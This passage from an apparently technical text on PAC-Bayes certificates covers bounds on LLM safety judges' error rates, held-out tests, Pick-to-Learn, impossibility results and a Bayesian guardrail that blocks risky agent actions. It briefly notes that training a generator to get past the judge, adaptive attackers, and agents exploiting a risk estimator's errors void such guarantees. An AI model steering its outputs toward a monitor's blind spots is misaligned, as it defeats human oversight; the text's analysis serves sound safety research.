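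On BeaverTails, the certificates are within two percentage points of the test error, which is tight for models of this size. On Egida, they are about twice the test error. They are also looser than the 0.269 of the worked example, mainly because the compressed judges made more training errors. The certificate for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard, 0.382, implies a training error of about 17%. The real codes are also slightly longer because they include a random seed and a record of the settings the team selected.

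LoRA-GT is less accurate than LoRA, though Lamb and colleagues describe the loss as generally slight. On BeaverTails, its test error is 2.1 to 6.7 points higher. On the two small benchmarks it is generally 3 to 9 points higher, which nearly doubles the error rate for some judges, but for the smaller Llama Guard on Aegis it is 16 points higher. Most of the difference appears before quantisation, so it comes from having so few adjustable parameters. A developer who only wants the most accurate judge would choose LoRA and do without this kind of certificate.

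For the Brier certificates, the baseline is a judge that ignores its input and always answers 50%, which has a Brier loss of exactly 0.25. All five LoRA-GT certificates on Egida are above that, between 0.307 and 0.337, so they don't guarantee that the judges do better than the baseline. On BeaverTails, the certificates are between 0.129 and 0.160.

The team concludes that the complexity of the adaptation affects the certificate more than the size of the judge does. The bound more or less guarantees this, because the base model adds nothing to the description length, whatever its size. A guard model with no adaptor likewise has almost nothing to encode, so on Egida it could have an error rate of 0.32 and still get a certificate of 0.36. Fine-tuning therefore improves the guarantee only if it removes enough errors to offset the description length it adds.

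An overall error rate also doesn't show which kinds of mistakes the judge makes. If 15% of responses are unsafe, a judge that labels every response safe has an error rate of 0.15, lower than every certificate in the table. The share of unsafe responses that the judge misses is more useful for oversight. The same method can bound this share using only the examples labelled unsafe, but m is then smaller.

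### What voids the certificate

The certificate applies to one distribution of prompts and responses, so a new generator voids it. Suppose a judge errs on 5% of ordinary responses and on 60% of responses that hide harmful advice inside a story. If these stories make up 5% of the certification sample, the judge's overall error rate is about 7.8%. If a new generator produces them 40% of the time, the error rate rises to 27%, although the judge hasn't changed. No one could have predicted this increase from the original sample, which contains only the old generator's responses.

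A new system prompt or sampling temperature has the same effect, since it changes the responses to the same requests. Training the generator to get past the judge is especially bad because it pushes the responses towards the judge's mistakes.

New users send different prompts. The certificate does allow for hostile users, and Egida consists entirely of attempts to get around safety training. But the certificate holds only if future attacks come from the same distribution as those in the sample, and attackers who notice which attacks succeed will send more of them, which changes the distribution.

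A certificate for a whole distribution does not apply separately to each part of it. The Egida certificates apply to a mixture of ten generators. If each generator wrote a tenth of the responses, a judge with an overall error rate of 0.10 could be wrong about every response from one of them.

The allowance for shifted robot environments would also work for judges, but it requires a known limit on how far the distribution has moved, and a model update doesn't come with one. Lamb and colleagues' remedy is to collect labelled examples from the new distribution and recompute the certificate, which takes one pass of the judge over the new sample. If the adaptor is unchanged, the judge was fixed before the new data were collected, so its description length no longer matters and a bound for a single model is enough.

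## Held-out tests, rival methods and impossibility results

In several earlier examples, an ordinary test on unused data gave a tighter guarantee than PAC-Bayes. This was true of the network at the centre of a trained prior and of reinforcement learners that could collect fresh runs. These examples raise the question of when a PAC-Bayes bound is worth computing.

### The binomial test-set bound

Suppose a predictor makes k errors on m held-out examples that played no part in choosing it. If its true error rate is p, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution. The test-set bound is the largest p for which k or fewer errors would still have a probability of at least δ:

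Σ C(m,i)·p^i·(1 − p)^(m−i) ≥ δ, summed over i from 0 to k

For losses of 0 or 1, no test-set bound is tighter than binomial tail inversion. The Chernoff bound, a common simplification, is the largest p for which kl(k/m‖p) is at most ln(1/δ)/m, where k is the number of errors on m test examples. When the posterior equals the prior, the kl form of the PAC-Bayes bound is almost the same, but has ln(2√m/δ) in place of ln(1/δ).

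| Bound | 50 errors in 1,000, δ = 0.05 | 1 error in 18, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial test set | 0.063 | 0.199 |
| Chernoff test set | 0.069 | 0.244 |
| PAC-Bayes kl form, zero divergence | 0.080 | 0.347 |

A held-out test leaves fewer examples for training. In the running example of 1,000 emails, the kl certificate is 0.117. A learner who trains on 700 emails and makes 15 errors on the other 300 gets a limit of 0.076. The test gives the better guarantee as long as the filter makes at most 25 errors on those 300 emails, a rate of 8.3%. PAC-Bayes gives the better guarantee only if training on 300 fewer emails pushes the error rate above that.

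A test-set bound is valid only if the predictor was chosen without using the test set. A learner who tests 1,000 filters on the same set and keeps the best one needs a union bound, which adds ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats to the confidence term and turns the test-set bound into an Occam bound.

### Thirty examples

PAC-Bayes should compare best with held-out testing when data are so scarce that setting aside a test set seriously harms training. Foong and colleagues studied this case, first in theory and then with samples of about 30 examples.

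Their theory concerns the general recipe, in which the user picks a convex function f to compare training risk with true risk. They prove that, for any f fixed in advance, the average certificate over samples is at least the average of

the kl inverse of l̂(Q,S) with budget ( D(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) )/m

This is the kl form without its ln(2√m) term. For 30 examples that term is 2.4 nats, slightly more than ln(1/δ) at δ = 0.1, so removing it would matter. It is an open problem whether some f always reaches the limit. Even if one does, the limit reduces to the Chernoff bound when Q equals P, and the Chernoff bound is looser than the binomial bound whenever the test contains both errors and correct answers. No choice of f can remove that difference, so matching the binomial bound would take a new proof technique.

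The experiments used artificial problems in which a learner labels points on a line. To see how tight each bound could be, the team trained neural networks on 80,000 such problems to turn a dataset into a prior and a posterior that make the bound as small as possible. They trained another network to produce classifiers with a low test error. They compared the bounds on 1,024 new problems, with between 0 and 80% of the data used to learn the prior or train the classifier.

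The kl form was the loosest. Catoni's bound, a bound with a learned f, and the theoretical limit were nearly identical, so a better f would hardly have helped. With 12 of the 30 examples used for the prior, Catoni's bound was slightly tighter than any Chernoff test-set bound. But the binomial test-set bound, with 12 examples for training and 18 for testing, was the tightest.

The classifier with the best guarantee, however, had roughly double the true error rate of the PAC-Bayes classifier, which had learned from all 30 examples. Holding out data therefore suits a user who needs the lowest certified error, but PAC-Bayes may give a more accurate predictor with a slightly looser certificate. The experiment can't settle how often this trade-off arises in practice, because it relied on 80,000 similar problems, which few users have.

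A common compromise is to test a model and then retrain it on all the data. The test result doesn't cover the retrained model, though the disagreement bound of Bazinet and colleagues can extend the result to that model if spare unlabelled examples are available.

The other argument for PAC-Bayes is that it can help explain a model's error rate, which a held-out test only measures. The divergence in the bound can show why one model generalises and another doesn't, as it did in Dziugaite and Roy's experiment with random labels.

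### Pick-to-Learn on a shared benchmark

Some rival methods also use all the data for both training and certification, but certify a single predictor. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, describe one that works with any training algorithm and any yes-or-no requirement, such as keeping a robot's cost below a threshold:

1. Start with an initial controller and an empty training list.
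2. Check the current controller on every example that is not on the list.
3. If it fails on any of them, add the worst failure to the list and retrain on the list.
4. Stop when the controller meets the requirement on every example outside the list.

The final controller depends only on the k examples on the list. The others resemble a test set on which it made no errors, except that the algorithm chose which examples to leave out. The bound accounts for this choice. With m examples, the limit on the failure rate is the solution ε of

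(δ/m) Σ ( C(j,k)/C(m,k) )·(1 − ε)^(−(m−j)) = 1, summed over j from k to m − 1

A shorter list gives a better guarantee.

Paccagnan and colleagues compared the method with PAC-Bayes on a benchmark from earlier PAC-Bayes work. A controller with two adjustable numbers has to steer a simple linear system with random disturbances, and a run fails if its total cost exceeds 4. The PAC-Bayes learner had a uniform prior over a grid of 10,000 controllers and drew one controller from its posterior. With 128 training runs and 99% confidence, the averages over 10,000 repetitions were:

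| | Pick-to-Learn | PAC-Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Certified failure rate | 0.294 | 0.353 |
| Actual failure rate | 0.164 | 0.179 |

Pick-to-Learn used one of the 128 runs to choose its initial controller. Its certificate corresponds to a list of 20 or 21 of the remaining 127 runs, about as many as a controller with a failure rate of 0.164 would fail on. A fresh test with 21 failures in 127 new runs would limit the failure rate to about 0.26, so using the same runs twice raised the method's limit only slightly.

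The comparison put PAC-Bayes at some disadvantage. It used a simple linear version of Catoni's bound, which is looser than the 2007 version, and a uniform prior over the grid, which ignores anything an engineer might know about good controllers. But PAC-Bayes also had an advantage, because its learner directly minimised a bound on the failure rate, while Pick-to-Learn trained on average cost.

A separate experiment compared Pick-to-Learn with an ordinary test set. The task was to use 2,000 examples to find a small region that would contain the final state of an oscillating system. The test-set method's certificates were at least as good, but the typical Pick-to-Learn region was about 11% smaller.

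Pick-to-Learn does worse when the training algorithm needs many examples. For the surrogates of the photograph classifier, its certificate was about twice as high as the PAC-Bayes one.

### One policy, many tasks

A PAC-Bayes certificate for a robot bounds its average failure rate across environments. An average success rate of 90% could mean that the robot succeeds nine times out of ten in every warehouse, or that it always succeeds in nine warehouses and never in a tenth. In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) certify the probability that a policy's expected performance on a new task is at least some threshold B, which distinguishes these two cases.

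Held-out tests take a trained policy as given, so they need no prior. The user draws n new tasks from the same distribution and runs the policy many times on each. For each task, the runs give a lower limit on the policy's expected performance, and this limit is wrong with probability at most β. The theorem then combines the number of limits below the threshold B with the chance that some limits are wrong.

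The experiments used β = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, and covered policies for grid worlds, simulated walking robots and navigation tasks specified by logical formulas. The certificates were always below the estimates from ten million runs per environment, and were closest to them when the policy was reliable.

The method could be tighter still. If the user samples 250 tasks and every limit is above B, the published formula certifies that at least 94.1% of new tasks meet the threshold. The ordinary test-set bound gives 98.2% if every task gets the same number of runs. In this bound, a task counts as an error when its limit is below B. A task whose true performance is below B has a limit of at least B with probability at most β, so the share of such tasks is at most the error rate divided by 1 − β.

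Either way, the guarantee requires new tasks after training. PAC-Bayes is more useful when tasks are too scarce to set any aside, but its usual bounds cover only the average.

### A learnable problem that PAC-Bayes can't explain

Some problems are easy to learn even though no PAC-Bayes bound of the usual kind can show it. Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, prove this for finding a cutoff on a line, one of the simplest problems in machine learning.

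Suppose a program gives every email a whole-number score from 1 to n, and all spam, and nothing else, scores above some unknown cutoff. A learner can set its cutoff at the highest score of any non-spam email in a sample of m emails. It then errs only on non-spam emails with higher scores. For any n, with probability at least 1 − δ, these make up at most ln(1/δ)/m of all emails, which is 0.3% when m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05.

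Livni and Moran show that for any learning algorithm, sample size and number N, however large, there is a distribution of scores, with a perfect cutoff, for which every prior P fails. With probability at least 1/16 over the sample, either D(Q‖P) exceeds N or the true risk of the posterior Q exceeds 1/4. This holds even if the prior depends on the true distribution, which no real user knows.

The proof uses Ramsey theory, a branch of combinatorics about patterns that must appear in any large enough structure. If n is large enough, there is a large set of scores on which the algorithm's output depends on the order of the sample's scores but hardly at all on their values. The difficult distribution draws scores uniformly from this set and puts the true cutoff in the middle.

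A posterior that does well must mostly label low scores "not spam" and high scores "spam". Since only the order of the scores matters, the probability of the label "spam" can change noticeably only where a new score passes one of the m sample scores, so it must jump by roughly 1/m or more at one of them. If we move that sample score, the jump moves with it. We can therefore infer the location of a sample score from the posterior. That location could be almost anywhere in a huge set, and no single prior can be close to the posteriors for most of these locations. The divergence between posterior and prior is at least of order ln(size of the set)/m², up to logarithmic factors.

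The order of the choices is essential because the distribution depends on the algorithm. If the distribution of scores were known in advance, the learner could use only about 1/ε cutoffs, spaced so that one is always within error ε of the true cutoff. A uniform prior over these cutoffs would keep the divergence to about ln(1/ε) nats.

The practical effect is much milder than the theorem might suggest. If scores are 64-bit numbers, a uniform prior over all 2^64 cutoffs limits the divergence to 44.4 nats. With 1,000 examples and no training errors, the kl certificate is 0.050, which is about 17 times the direct limit of 0.003 but still useful. With 50 examples, the certificate is 0.63, worse than the 0.5 error rate of random guessing. The theorem's lower limit on the number of examples that PAC-Bayes needs grows very slowly, like the number of times one must take the logarithm of n to reach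 1. For n = 2^64 and base-2 logarithms, that number is 5.

### Replies and extensions

According to the NeurIPS 2020 meta-review, reviewers objected that Livni and Moran's paper used a relatively loose PAC-Bayes bound. Livni and Moran replied that Seeger's tighter kl form can fail too. In their theorem, the divergence itself is large, so changing how the bound compares training risk with true risk doesn't help. They also noted that the result covers any class that contains the one-dimensional cutoffs, including linear classifiers with many features.

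A different kind of prior does avoid the problem. *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (2021) pairs each of the m training examples with one from an imagined second sample. The prior may depend on all the pairs, but not on which member of each pair is the training example. Only about 2m cutoffs then need prior weight, because cutoffs between the same two neighbouring scores label all 2m emails identically. For a suitable learner, the divergence is at most ln(2m), or 7.6 nats for 1,000 training examples, and the bound shrinks like (ln m)/m. Nobody has to collect the second sample, because the limit on the divergence holds whatever that sample contains.

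The same result applies to any class with finite VC dimension d, with a divergence of at most d ln(2m). The answer to Livni and Moran therefore depends on the VC dimension, as the transport bound for classification did.

With ordinary priors, the limitation extends beyond cutoffs. *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) shows that the usual approach can work for a whole class only if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on a learner that must label examples one at a time, even when some model in the class labels them all correctly. For cutoffs on an unlimited range, this number is infinite because the adversary can keep choosing a score near the middle of the remaining range. *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (2022) derives a similar lower limit on the PAC-Bayes bound for minimising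 a convex loss, a smooth-looking task. Its construction needs a number of dimensions that grows exponentially with the sample size.

### Certifying a rare failure

For safety, the size of the sample is often a more pressing problem than these impossibility results. Suppose a team wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, and that it never fails in any run they observe. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in m runs is (1 − p)^m, so the test-set bound requires

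m ≥ ln(1/δ)/(−ln(1 − p)) ≈ 3.0/0.0001 ≈ 30,000

The kl form replaces ln(1/δ) with D(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ):

| Bound | Failure-free runs needed |
|---|---|
| Held-out test | 30,000 |
| PAC-Bayes, zero divergence | 94,000 |
| PAC-Bayes, 20 nats | 300,000 |
| PAC-Bayes, 5,144 nats | 52 million |

The last figure uses the divergence of the smallest network that Dziugaite and Roy certified in their MNIST experiments. If each run takes a minute, the held-out test takes three weeks and the PAC-Bayes certificate with a divergence of 20 nats takes seven months.

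These figures also assume no failures. With a single failure, the held-out test needs about 47,000 runs instead of 30,000. A system that fails once in 20,000 runs comfortably meets the requirement, but has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. A system would need a failure rate of about 1 in 280,000 to have a 90% chance.

Here, training on all the data does little to make up for the extra nats. PAC-Bayes would be the better choice only if the team could not spare 30,000 runs from training but could still collect several hundred thousand in total. It is usually more sensible to train on whatever data are available and use the rest of the budget for a test.

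### From an average to a single input

A certified failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is an average over inputs, so it gives little information about how likely the system is to fail on a particular one. The system might fail one time in 10,000 on every input, or it might fail every time on a kind of input that makes up one ten-thousandth of the total. By Markov's inequality, at most 1% of inputs, weighted by how often they occur, can have a failure probability of 1% or more. The certificate doesn't identify those inputs, and a hostile user may look for them.

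More data from the same distribution would lower the average but would not solve this problem. An input outside the sample can have any failure probability unless we assume something that relates it to the inputs in the sample, and neither PAC-Bayes nor a held-out test makes such an assumption.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) aim for a guardrail that checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks it if the risk of harm is too high. They start with a countable list of theories about the world, each of which predicts a probability of harm for every context and action. They assume that one theory on the list is true and has positive prior weight. Observations then update the prior to a Bayesian posterior over the theories.

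If every theory on the list were equally likely to be true, the safe choice would be to trust the most pessimistic one. The posterior lets us ignore pessimistic theories that the data have made implausible. Bengio and colleagues rank the theories from highest to lowest posterior weight and keep each theory whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in this set at all times. The highest harm probability given by any theory in the set is then an upper bound on the true harm probability, for every context at once.

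The proof relies on the fact that the expected value of the inverse of the true theory's posterior weight never rises as data arrive. By a version of Markov's inequality for whole sequences, the probability that the weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. The observations don't have to be independent, so the result also covers data that an agent gathers through its own actions.

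The limit can be very sensitive to δ. In one example, three theories start with equal prior weights, and after some observations their weights are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Under these theories, a proposed action has harm probabilities of 0.001, 0.02 and 0.5, respectively. At δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.0167. Setting α = 0.015 excludes the third theory, and the limit is 0.02. At δ = 0.01, α must be below 0.0033, so the third theory stays and the limit rises to 0.5.

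The team tested the guardrail on an agent that repeatedly chooses among ten slot machines, any of which explodes if it pays out too much. The 1,024 possible theories had equal prior weights, so a guarantee at δ = 0.05 requires α below 0.00005. With very small values of α, the guardrail blocked almost every action, which prevented most explosions but also most rewards. With values close to 1, explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging the theories' harm predictions, which has no such guarantee.

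The assumption that the list contains the truth is much stronger than any assumption in McAllester's theorem, where a bad prior only loosens the certificate. Here a prior that leaves out the true theory removes the guarantee, and the data may not reveal the omission, because a theory can predict every past observation well and still be wrong about an untried action. Even with the right theory on the list, the user must know a lower limit on its prior weight to choose α. Bengio and colleagues list further open problems, including how to compute the posterior for realistic sets of theories, limit excessive caution, and stop an agent from exploiting errors in a neural network that estimates the risk.
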